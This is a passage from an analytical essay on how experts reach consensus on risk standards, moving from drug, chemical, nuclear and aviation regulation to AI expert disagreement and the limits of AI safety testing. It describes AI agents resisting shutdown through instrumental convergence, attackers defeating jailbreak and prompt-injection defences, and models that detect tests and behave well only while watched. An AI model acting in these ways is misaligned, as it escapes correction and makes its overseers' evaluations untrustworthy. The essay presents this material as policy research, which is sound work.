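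Much less evidence followed. The Senate Special Committee on Aging (2010) heard that few studies had examined whether herbal supplements were safe or effective. GAO found that the FDA had limited information even about how many supplement firms existed and what they sold. Reports linked ephedra, a stimulant popular for weight loss, to nearly 150 deaths. The FDA didn't issue a rule against it until February 2004, almost ten years after the supplements law. Corporate Counsel Business Journal reports that makers of low-dose products then sued, arguing that there was no scientific proof against their products. A drug company could not have used that argument, because missing proof counts against a drug.

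The comparison is imperfect because companies can rarely patent a herb, so they have less to gain from an expensive trial whatever the law says. Broader figures roughly support the same conclusion. Cranor (2008), in *Information Generation and Use Under Proposition 65*, cites a 1984 survey by the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, which looked for toxicity data on thousands of substances. It found none for 78% of the chemicals produced in the largest quantities, 56% of cosmetics, 46% of food additives, 36% of pesticides and 25% of drugs. Cranor blames laws that let regulators act only after a product is on sale. Drugs and pesticides, which need approval, had the smallest gaps. But a quarter of drugs still had no data, so the age of a product and the way officials enforced the law probably mattered too.

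A default can fall between unrestricted sale and a ban. Under Proposition 65, which California's voters passed in 1986, a business that exposes people to a listed chemical must warn them unless it can show that the exposure is low enough. For a carcinogen, that means a lifetime cancer risk of no more than 1 in 100,000. Each exposure without a warning can cost the business $2,500. The state can list a chemical because a recognised scientific body has already identified it as dangerous, without repeating the argument. Cranor reports that companies removed lead from dishes and mercury from nasal spray, but he acknowledges that someone would still need to check whether exposure fell further in California than elsewhere.

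Cass Sunstein argued that a rule of "caution first" contradicts itself. Patients can die while waiting for a good drug, so caution seems to forbid both approving the drug and delaying it. Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (2011), replied that some default has to apply in the meantime and that legislators can make exceptions where delay would be dangerous. The treaty that banned the pesticide DDT, for example, lets countries register to keep using it against mosquitoes. He also pointed out that the United States built the world's most innovative drug industry under a restrictive default. He conceded that reviewing products in advance is expensive and needs highly trained officials, and would reserve it for serious threats that lawsuits and insurance can't handle.

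Sachs answers the charge of contradiction, but a restrictive default can still discourage testing. If the test in the earlier example cost $80 million, the maker would lose $10 million on average by running it. Without the test, the product would stay off the market and nobody would learn whether it was safe.

A restrictive default also doesn't help if the dispute isn't really about evidence. Risk assessments of modified crops satisfied Europe's scientific committees, but governments still couldn't agree on approval. Nor does it help if the evidence is too expensive to gather. No company could pay for a study of low-dose radiation that followed 10 million people until they died. A restrictive default is therefore most likely to bring experts together when they disagree about facts that an affordable test could settle.

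### How much nine cases can prove

Eight yes-or-no conditions can combine in 256 ways, and nine cases can cover at most nine of them. The cases also aren't fully independent. The FAA took its one-in-a-billion limit from British guidance, and the nuclear industry took fault trees from the missile programme. Agreement between two fields is weaker evidence if both learned from the same engineers than if they reached the same answer separately.

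Researchers also tend to study famous successes rather than failures. Suppose that 80 of 100 technology disputes involve a disaster, and that a quarter of disputes end in agreement whether or not there was a disaster. Someone who studies only the 25 successes will find a disaster in about 20 of them and may conclude that disasters produce agreement. But about 60 of the 75 failures would also involve a disaster, which is the same proportion.

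Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compares nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation. Özcan found that in all four, government agencies commonly define acceptable risk and developers have to demonstrate that their products are suitably safe. All four systems are well established, so the comparison can't show whether these features produced the safety record. Europe's law on genetically modified crops has similar features, and it produced decades of deadlock.

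Successes look more orderly in hindsight than they were. Wellock warns that the later reputation of the Reactor Safety Study gave histories of risk assessment a "narrative of inevitability". In 1972 Stephen Hanauer, the adviser who had called General Electric's figures nonsense, asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Commissioner Ramey resisted the study until May 1973. By then a lawyer for antinuclear groups had threatened to sue for the suppressed accident estimates, and the Atomic Energy Commission's leaders had decided they would have to release them. Blocking the study would therefore no longer have kept alarming numbers out of the newspapers. A historian whose account ended in January 1979, when the regulator withdrew its support for the study's summary, would have counted risk assessment as a failure.

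Some of the eight conditions may also be results of agreement. American and European aviation regulators set up their joint working groups in the 1990s, after they had agreed on the limit for catastrophic failures, so the groups can help explain the later rule on hidden failures but not the limit. In medicine the influence ran both ways. Pharmacologists already favoured trials before the 1962 law, and the law then helped make trials the accepted method. The safety law of 1938 is better evidence that a default can come before agreement, because Congress demanded proof of safety without specifying any tests.

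Of these conditions, the default rule has the best causal evidence, because it varies within one country while much else stays the same. The FDA treats drugs and supplements differently, and surgeons, who don't need its permission for a new operation, have run far fewer randomised trials than drug companies. Other explanations are possible, but they differ between the two comparisons. The first could reflect the difficulty of patenting a herb, and the second the difficulty of arranging a sham operation.

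### When agreement is evidence of knowledge

Experts can agree and be wrong, so a government also needs a way to tell whether to trust a consensus. Miller asks what best explains the agreement. The experts may have good grounds and be right, they may be right by luck, or they may share a bias that none of them notices. They may also have decided to present a single position, as the geneticists did in 1956.

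Miller argues that knowledge is the best explanation for agreement when the experts share standards of evidence and mean the same things by their terms, when different kinds of evidence point to the same conclusion, and when the experts are socially diverse. He treats each condition as a matter of degree.

American nuclear officials' old estimate of one major accident per million reactor-years does badly on this test. It came from polls and judgement rather than several lines of evidence, and many of those who repeated it worked for an agency that promoted reactors or for companies that sold them. Rasmussen's team later estimated a much higher rate.

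Aviation has better evidence because its engineers can compare component tests with accident investigations and the record of aircraft in service, and those sources come from companies and governments with different interests. Much less evidence supported Boeing's assumption that pilots would quickly correct a fault in the 737 MAX. The FAA's agreement added little assurance because the agency had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees.

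Philosophers disagree about whether diversity matters in its own right. In *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, Miller describes an alternative from Jacob Stegenga, who would look only at whether the experts considered all the available evidence, judged it by several relevant criteria and used methods that limited their room for interpretation. Stegenga thinks too many viewpoints can make it harder to limit interpretation. Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, backed by studies of patients, animals and cells that all look sound. If tobacco companies had paid for every study, the conclusion could easily be false. Stegenga would expect better methods to expose the problem, and they might, but a legislator who can't judge a toxicology paper can still find out who paid for it. Diversity is therefore a useful check for outsiders, even if it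 is only a sign of good evidence.

When experts agree on a rule for conflicting reasons, their agreement fails Miller's test. The engineers' agreement on a ten-tonne limit for the bridge gave the town a limit it could enforce, but no reason to believe anything about the cable. An enforceable limit can be enough to make an agreement worth having, provided nobody later cites the agreement as proof of the facts.

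### Calling a meeting

Governments sometimes try to produce consensus by inviting experts to a conference. The US National Institutes of Health began doing this for disputed medical treatments in 1977. Its panels worked like juries, with members who were respected in their fields but had no financial or career interest in the topic.

The philosopher Miriam Solomon thinks such conferences rarely add knowledge. A consensus statement is premature if the evidence is too weak to settle the question, and redundant if the evidence is clear. A conference helps only in the short period when there is enough evidence but people haven't recognised what it shows, and Solomon argues that the institutes usually missed that period. She accepts that the conferences helped to publicise conclusions and give them authority.

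Laszlo Kosolosky and Jeroen Van Bouwel, in *Explicating different ways of consensus making*, object that Solomon examined only two of more than 150 conferences in detail, without showing that they were typical. They also distinguish consensus among scientists from consensus about what society should do with the science. An American conference considered breast cancer screening in 1977. A Danish one in 1983 reached a different conclusion and didn't recommend general screening even for women over 50. This difference would be surprising if conferences only announced what researchers already agreed on. Solomon answers that countries have different resources and values, and new evidence could also have appeared in those six years. But she thereby partly concedes that conferences do more than announce agreement, because they can weigh resources and values, which a clinical trial can't do.

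Asilomar was premature by Solomon's standard, since the participants had no measurements. But they were deciding which precautions to take until measurements were available, and a meeting was a reasonable way to do that. It would have been a poor way to decide whether modified bacteria could spread cancer, which biologists later investigated by experiment.

### Keeping more than one standard

Solomon also doubts that scientists should aim for consensus. Rival theories often each explain something the others can't, and she would divide research effort among them in proportion to their success. Temple University, where she teaches, quotes her as recommending a "developing, untidy, methodological pluralism" for medicine.

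Computer models give this some support. Miller describes Kevin Zollman's simulations of scientists who share results and revise their beliefs. The group usually finds the truth if its members hold strong and varied opinions, or if results spread quickly. When both conditions hold, people with weaker opinions are won over too quickly, and the group may abandon the right idea before anyone has tested it properly. Other modellers added scientists whose biases never change, and found that the group could settle on a falsehood or stay divided permanently. Which model resembles a real profession is a matter of judgement.

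Dissent can also be a tactic, as when companies have paid for research meant to keep a question open so that they could go on selling under a permissive default. Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner proposed counting dissent as harmful when the research breaks established standards and protects producers at the public's expense, and when wrongly rejecting the accepted view would do serious harm, mostly to people other than the producers. Beatty and Alfred Moore would let a group adopt a position while openly recording who disagreed, as long as the minority accepts that it had a fair hearing. Kosolosky and Van Bouwel doubt that minorities will often agree that their hearing was fair. Even when they don't, a regulator can use a published dissent to see which assumption to check first when new evidence arrives.

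Separate regulators can protect people from each other's mistakes. Suppose each regulator has a 10% chance of approving a dangerous product. With one regulator for the whole world, there is a 10% chance that everyone is exposed. With two that make mistakes independently and each cover half the world, that chance falls to 1%, and there is an 18% chance that half the world is exposed. The average number of people exposed is the same, but worldwide exposure is much rarer, and when only half the world is exposed, the other half shows what would have happened without the product. Thalidomide followed this pattern, since European doctors discovered the harm while Kelsey was still keeping the drug off the American market. The protection weakens if both regulators rely on the same studies and share the same assumptions.

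But if the harm can cross borders, a mistake by either regulator exposes everyone. The chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%, nearly double the 10% risk with a single regulator. Separate standards are therefore easier to defend for pills and airbags than for experiments that could start a pandemic.

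## What do AI experts disagree about?

Some disputes about AI are over facts that an affordable test could settle. Others are over events that have never happened, or over which harms matter most. In these disputes, the people arguing often trained in different fields and trust different kinds of evidence.

### Five communities and the standards they would write

Researchers who study catastrophic risk and loss of control start from instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would find some of the same intermediate steps useful. For example, an AI agent with the goal of keeping a factory's output high can't do this once somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even though nobody told it to value its own survival. An agent trying to cure a disease would have the same reason. Aviation regulators could learn from each crash, but if an AI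 system were capable enough to prevent its own shutdown, people might get no chance to correct the mistake. These researchers want risk thresholds, stated levels of risk or capability above which a developer must add safeguards or stop. They also want developers to have to prove that a system is safe before releasing it.

Researchers who study present harms and fairness can point to people whom AI has already failed. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. All three misclassified lighter-skinned men less than 1% of the time, but one misclassified darker-skinned women almost 35% of the time. An average over all faces would have hidden most of this difference. A standard from these researchers would require companies to measure errors in actual use, separately for each affected group, and to let outsiders audit the results.

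*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes a complaint that each of these two communities has about the other. Ethics researchers say that work on improbable future disasters takes money and talent away from people who are suffering now. Safety researchers say that calls for justice or inclusivity are often too vague for an engineer to build into a model. The first complaint is hard to check because nobody knows where the money would otherwise have gone. The face study partly answers the second, since an engineer can work to meet a target error rate.

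Safety engineers from aviation, nuclear power and other older industries object to calling a model safe or unsafe in itself. The same language model might be harmless when it drafts letters and dangerous when it advises a control room. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has long argued that accidents can happen even when every component works as its designers intended, because the components can interact in dangerous ways. Engineers in this tradition would ask for a safety case for each stated use, with limits on where the system may operate. This is difficult for frontier models because developers sell them for almost any use.

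Security specialists assume that somebody is trying to make the system fail. An attacker doesn't choose inputs at random, so the rule of three doesn't apply, and a long run of successful tests is weak evidence that the system will withstand an attack. In October 2025, researchers from several AI companies and universities attacked 12 published defences meant to stop people from getting a model to ignore its safeguards or hiding instructions in what it reads. They beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported near-zero success rates for attackers. Security specialists would therefore require tests by skilled attackers who know how the defence works, and would limit what a model can access in case the defence still fails.

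Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2025 essay that AI is a "normal technology". They compared it to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around it. On this view, people will have time to adapt and can stay in control. They also pointed out that a request for a persuasive email doesn't show a model whether the sender is a salesman or a fraudster, so an email filter is a better place to stop the fraud. They favour rules for particular uses, incident reporting and stronger defences throughout society, and they oppose restricting who may build powerful models.

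Their case depends on slow adoption. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), an international research agenda, reports that revenue from frontier models grew by over 400% in a year. This weakens their case but doesn't refute it, because sales can grow much faster than companies hand over important decisions to AI.

### How far apart are ethics and safety?

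Roytburg and Miller measured how often the ethics and safety communities work together. They collected 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and used keywords to sort them into ethics, safety or a mixture. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-authorships were within one community. If the authors who wrote only about safety and those who wrote only about ethics had paired up at random, the figure would have been about 50%, because the two groups are similar in size.

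The separation is real, but other results make it look less sharp. About half of the authors had used vocabulary from both fields. Roytburg and Miller warned that contact between the two communities depends on a few well-connected people, because the top 5% of authors sat on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the two communities. But when they shuffled the ethics and safety labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%, so most of that concentration comes from how researchers collaborate in general.

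A better sign of distance is the share of author pairs, with one author from each community, who are linked by a chain of up to five co-authorships. Only 16.9% were linked, compared with 21.5% when the community labels were shuffled. But co-authorship doesn't capture whether people read and cite each other's work without writing together.

### Tool or agent?

Besides the split between people who study today's harms and people who study future ones, machine-learning researchers disagree about what advanced AI will be like. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of them authors at a leading machine-learning conference, and got 111 responses. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe for humanity.) About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, and 9.3%, or at most about ten people, were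 safety researchers.

The answers tended to fall into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool thought that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

| Statement | All who agreed | Safety researchers (average, 1–5) | Academics | Industry |
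|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

(Field's abstract gives 78% for the first statement.) Since 77% and 43% add up to 120%, at least a fifth of respondents must have thought both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks were overstated. These beliefs are compatible, just as an engineer can think that critics exaggerate the danger of a bridge collapsing and still want someone to inspect the cables.

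Field thought much of the scepticism came from not knowing the safety literature. Only 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all, which doesn't match Field's table.) People who knew the idea better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in that answer. The influence could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

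Field partly tested this by giving each respondent one of four short articles, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news story, and opinions barely moved. But a few minutes of reading is a weak test, and people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. The survey also predates much of the spread of AI agents, which may have changed what respondents would call a tool.

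### Facts, forecasts and values

In *Why They Disagree* (first published in December 2025, revised in September 2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong tried to find exactly where opposing arguments diverge. They used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and March 2026, and sorted the premises into five types: facts about the present, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgements.

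The models then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones, including arguments by people who had never met, and looked for the root disagreements, the ones that would remain if the speakers settled all the others. On existential risk, 40.1% of the root disagreements were about cause and effect, 25.7% about forecasts, 19.0% about present facts, and 11.1% about values.

One pair was Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligent system permanently. Both treated human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expected AI capabilities to grow gradually and thought good AI systems would protect people from bad ones, as spam filters block unwanted email. Yampolskiy replied, in effect, that a spam filter can make mistakes because nobody dies, but an existential mistake would leave no chance to try again.

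The mix differed for other risks. Almost half of the root disagreements about jobs were about forecasts. In the debate over AI companions, guests disagreed more about values, such as whether comfort from a machine counts as genuine human connection. But that sample was too small to be sure of the difference.

Podcast guests are an odd sample of experts, and they choose their arguments for an audience. Speakers also left more than 40% of their value judgements unstated, so the models had to infer them. A more serious limitation for standard-setting is that the podcast arguments were mostly about whether the danger was real, so disagreements about how much risk to accept could easily have gone undetected. Two people can agree that extinction is unacceptable but disagree about how large a chance of it to accept in return for cheaper medicines or faster economic growth.

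### Eight weeks of argument

If the disagreement is mostly about causes and forecasts, long discussion might reduce it. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, studied this in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned participants were all specialists recommended by people at the project's funder and in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

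At the start, the median concerned participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.10%. By the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. The sceptics may have had little influence on even the concerned group's small drop, because three of the six who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention AI had begun to get from politicians and the public.

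Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that humans wiped out large animals on most continents when they arrived, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps.

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions with answers due by 2030 that would change people's minds. These don't necessarily bring people together. Suppose a concerned expert and a sceptic start at 25% and 1%, and the crux is whether an AI system will be able to copy itself and resist being shut down. The expert thinks this 60% likely, and would move to 35% if it happened and 10% if it didn't. The sceptic thinks it 10% likely, and would move to 5.5% or 0.5%:

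expert: 0.6 × 35% + 0.4 × 10% = 25%

sceptic: 0.1 × 5.5% + 0.9 × 0.5% = 1%

If the system passes the test, both become more worried, but the gap between them grows from 24 percentage points to 29.5. If it fails, the gap shrinks to 9.5. In the real project, the institute calculated that one of the best cruxes, similar to this one, would narrow a 22.7-point gap by about 1.2 points on average.

Small changes in belief are common in this kind of exercise. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had worked with their opponents said their beliefs had changed, 24% said their beliefs had not changed, and most of the rest said it was complicated.

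A government also can't simply pick the group with the better record. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares superforecasters' and specialists' forecasts on 38 questions, which were asked in a 2022 tournament and had answers by mid-2025, and finds the two groups about equally accurate overall. Even if one group had been clearly more accurate over those three years, it might still be wrong about 2100.

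### What a larger panel thinks in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 of them rated AI's likely impact by 2040 for the second time in nine months, using a ten-point scale where electricity scores 8 and agriculture 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap roughly halved, probably because both groups were watching the same technology improve. Most individuals changed their rating by less than a point.

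The panel was also fairly united on smaller disasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey from May and June, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the median member of the public 35%.

The experts' median probability of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 2% if AI progressed slowly until 2030 and 10% if it progressed rapidly. Part of the disagreement about danger is therefore a disagreement about how fast AI will progress, which time will settle. But individual forecasts varied widely around these medians. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from differences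 between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

Some specialists doubt that such numbers mean much. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that answers to expert surveys depend on how the question is worded, who replies and which figures they have already seen. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that the main problem with AI is ignorance rather than chance. If a die has a star on one face, two blank faces and three faces that nobody has seen, the chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and at most 4/6. CSET would report both limits, because a single number in between would hide how little anyone knows. The experts who refused to give the Atomic Energy Commission a probability in the 1950s had a similar worry.

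### Where they already agree

In 2023 Jonas Schuett and colleagues asked 92 experts from leading AI laboratories, universities and civil society whether they agreed with 50 statements about what the laboratories should do. Of the 51 who replied, 98% agreed that laboratories should assess risks before releasing a model, test it for dangerous capabilities and let outsiders audit it. On average the respondents agreed with all 50 statements. Many of them already worked on the risks of advanced AI, so the sample left out much of the opposition. A standard would start to cost laboratories money when it stopped a release, and the survey didn't establish which test result should do that.

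The Singapore Consensus drew on a wider group. It began at a conference that Singapore's government organised in April 2025, where researchers agreed on priorities in three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. The 2026 edition added a fourth, preparing society for failures and misuse, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. That edition had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. Its priorities include loss of control, sexual abuse images and harm to users' mental health, so researchers who focus on future harms and those who focus on present ones could both find their concerns in it.

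Casper and Mindermann stress that the document is a scientific agenda and not a policy. They also explain that agreement was possible because sharing this research helps everyone and puts companies and countries at little competitive disadvantage. A rule that delayed a profitable model would be much harder to agree on.

### Which disagreements would block a standard?

| Object | Main disagreement | Would it block a common standard? |
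|---|---|---|
| Facts | Whether advanced systems will resist control, and how soon | It would block a rule that depends on an agreed probability, but not a duty to test |
| Methods | Whether theory, tests of the model, attacks or experience in use should count most | Yes, if the rule accepts only one kind of evidence |
| Acceptable risk | How much danger the benefits justify, and which harms come first | It would block a single overall limit, but not separate limits for different harms |
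| Legal rules | Whether developers need approval before release, and whether to regulate models or uses | Yes |

The gap between 20% and 0.12% matters less than it seems, because a regulator who applied the American nuclear goals to AI would demand safeguards on either estimate. Those goals, described earlier, let a plant add one in 2 million to its neighbours' annual risk of accidental death. Spread evenly over the 77 years to 2100, the sceptics' 0.12% is about one in 64,000 a year, for an event that would probably kill most people. That is about 30 times higher than the nuclear goal allows, and the concerned group's figure is more than 5,000 times higher. Several of the sceptics also said that the gap mattered less for policy, and one thought that a 1% chance of losing most of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance. People who expect AI to save many lives might accept more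 risk, but that is a disagreement about acceptable risk and not about the forecast.

Disagreements about method are harder to avoid, because someone who distrusts a test won't be reassured when a model passes it. A regulator could ask for several kinds of evidence, as nuclear regulators did when they kept probability calculations as well as layers of protection. A developer could report error rates for different groups, hire people to attack the model, and write a safety case for the most dangerous uses. This would cost more, but nobody would have to give up a method. The result would be an incompletely theorised agreement, in which each community supports the package for its own reasons. The package would fail for any hazard that none of the methods could detect, and many researchers who study loss of control think it is one.

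Experts have the least room to compromise on the default rule. Catastrophic-risk researchers generally want the developer to prove safety before release, while Narayanan and Kapoor think that controls on who can build models would concentrate power and make society less resilient. Regulators could apply a restrictive default only to the most capable models, but they would still need to agree on which models those are. Allowing release is also hard to reverse for models that anyone can download. Casper and Mindermann note that the risks spread across borders once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and no regulator can recall every copy.

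## Can AI safety be measured well enough to support one standard?

A regulator can set a limit on the errors of an AI system that classifies faces or brakes a car, because those errors are common enough to count. The harms that most divide AI experts, such as a permanent loss of control or a pandemic that a model helped someone start, have never happened, so nobody can count them. Researchers instead measure things that might lead to these harms, such as a model's capabilities and how often its safeguards fail. A standard could rest on these measurements only if they predict what happens outside the test.

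### What 30,000 trials would show

Suppose a regulator requires that a model help with no more than one in 10,000 dangerous requests. A developer could support a claim to meet this limit with 30,000 independent trials and no failures, by the rule of three. This test is easy to run on a chatbot, since a computer can send it 30,000 prompts in a day.

A good model could easily fail this test. If its true failure rate is one in 20,000, half the limit, it would average 1.5 failures in 30,000 trials and have only a 22% chance of none. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) therefore chooses the number of trials to limit the chances of both passing a bad system and failing a good one. In this example, the developer could run 195,000 trials and allow up to 12 failures. A model exactly at the limit would then pass less than 5% of the time, and one with half that failure rate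 would pass about 80%.

It is much harder to make the trials independent. Suppose a tester writes 300 dangerous requests and has a computer reword each one 100 times. If the model treats every version of a request alike, the tester has really run only 300 trials, enough to support a limit of one in 100. In practice, wording does matter. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, cite research in which small changes to a prompt's format made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time. The true number of independent trials is therefore somewhere between 300 and 30,000. Survey statisticians have a rough correction for this:

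effective trials = total trials ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of versions of each request, and ρ measures how alike their results are, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). If m is 100 and ρ is 0.1, the 30,000 trials give only as much information as about 2,750 independent ones, which supports an upper limit on the failure rate of only about one in 900. A tester who sees no failures can't estimate ρ from the results and must assume a value.

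The trials also have to resemble real use, and attackers make that difficult. If one wording in 10,000 defeats the safeguards, someone trying wordings at random has a 95% chance of finding one within 30,000 attempts. They can then reuse or publish it, and the failure rate is close to 100% for anyone who uses it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has instead measured how much effort an attack takes. In December 2025 it reported that its experts had bypassed the safeguards of every system they had tested. This took about 10 minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. A regulator could use such figures to compare safeguards, but a more skilled attacker might need less time.

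A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, the best model would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Suppose a model recognises 99% of tests and behaves perfectly in them, but otherwise fails once in 100 requests. In 30,000 trials it would fail about three times, so the tester would report a failure rate of one in 10,000, a hundredth of the true rate. More trials would not correct this error, but testers could reduce it by using requests that closely resemble real ones, or by checking how the model behaves after release.

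Finally, developers keep changing their models. Failure-free flights build a regulator's confidence in an aircraft only while its design stays the same. After updating an AI model, the developer has to show that the old results still apply.

### Measuring ability

When nobody can estimate the probability of harm, evaluators can at least test whether a model is capable of causing it. METR, a non-profit in California, publishes the best-known general measure of ability. METR gives models a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a human expert. A model's "50% time horizon" is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time.

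To find that point, METR needs both tasks that a model can do and tasks that it can't. In 2026 it was running out of the harder tasks, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. If the law had required extra safeguards above 24 hours, the developer and the regulator could have cited this same result to support opposite conclusions about whether the model needed them.

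The choice of analysis also affects the results. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) found that plausible errors in the human completion times could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A regulator could therefore rely on the trend to decide how often to test, but would have less reason to trust any one model's score.

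Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always raise difficulty by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and concluded that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A developer whose model is a factor of ten below a threshold may therefore have a lot of time or very little before the model reaches it.

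Even a precise 50% horizon would be of little use for judging safety, because a 50% success rate is a poor choice of safety limit. A careful user needs a model that almost never fails, while an attacker can keep trying until one attempt works. If a model succeeds at an attack 5% of the time and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 60 times has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Measuring high reliability also takes far more tasks. METR (2026) estimated in January that a 99% horizon would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length. By the same reasoning, showing a failure rate below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tasks. If each task took a person eight hours, having someone do every task once to check its length would take about 120 years of full-time work.

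Faulty tasks also limit how well ability can be measured. METR noted that if 2% of the tasks are broken, even a perfect model scores 98%, so its 99% horizon appears to be zero. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped relying on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems, after an audit found tests that rejected correct solutions. The set was already a cleaned-up version of an older one. Such faults make a model look less capable than it is, so a rule that applies only above some level of ability could miss a model it should cover. They are also a reason not to name a particular test in law.

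Tests can also overstate ability. The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts based on these charts with data from inside OpenAI and Google, and found that AI managed much shorter tasks in real research. He blamed the evaluators' preference for tasks that a computer can mark. METR responded to this kind of criticism in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). But open-ended tasks need human judges, who may disagree. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities that matter for AI research as "getting harder to measure".

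### Five candidate standards

| Standard | What a developer would have to show | What experts must agree on first |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | The model lacks a dangerous ability, or has extra safeguards | Which abilities matter and how to test for them |
| Numerical risk threshold | The probability of a stated harm is below a limit | The limit and how to estimate the probability |
| Statistical certification | Failures under defined conditions are rarer than a limit | The limit, the conditions and what counts as a failure |
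| Safety case | A convincing argument that the model is safe enough for a stated use | What would make the argument convincing, and who judges it |
| Process standard | The company studies its risks and acts on what it finds | Which steps to require |

Several developers already use capability thresholds in their own policies. Experts who disagree about the probability of a catastrophe can still agree that a model able to help a novice make a biological weapon needs strong safeguards. But the developers set the thresholds themselves and decide what to do when a model reaches them. Özcan compared the policies in force in October 2024 and found that for a model with roughly this ability, Anthropic promised to halt both development and release, while OpenAI promised to halt only release.

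A threshold can also be too vague for anyone to know when a model has crossed it. In November 2026 METR reported on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The blogger Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company seemed to have crossed it already. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed that AI was speeding up the research but said it was hard to know by how much.

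A numerical threshold would be clearer, but it wouldn't improve the measurement. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8. If the threshold were a doubling of the earlier rate, this result couldn't show whether Anthropic had crossed it. A regulator could require safeguards unless the whole interval was below the threshold. That would sometimes mean requiring them for a safe model, but it would give the developer a reason to pay for better measurements.

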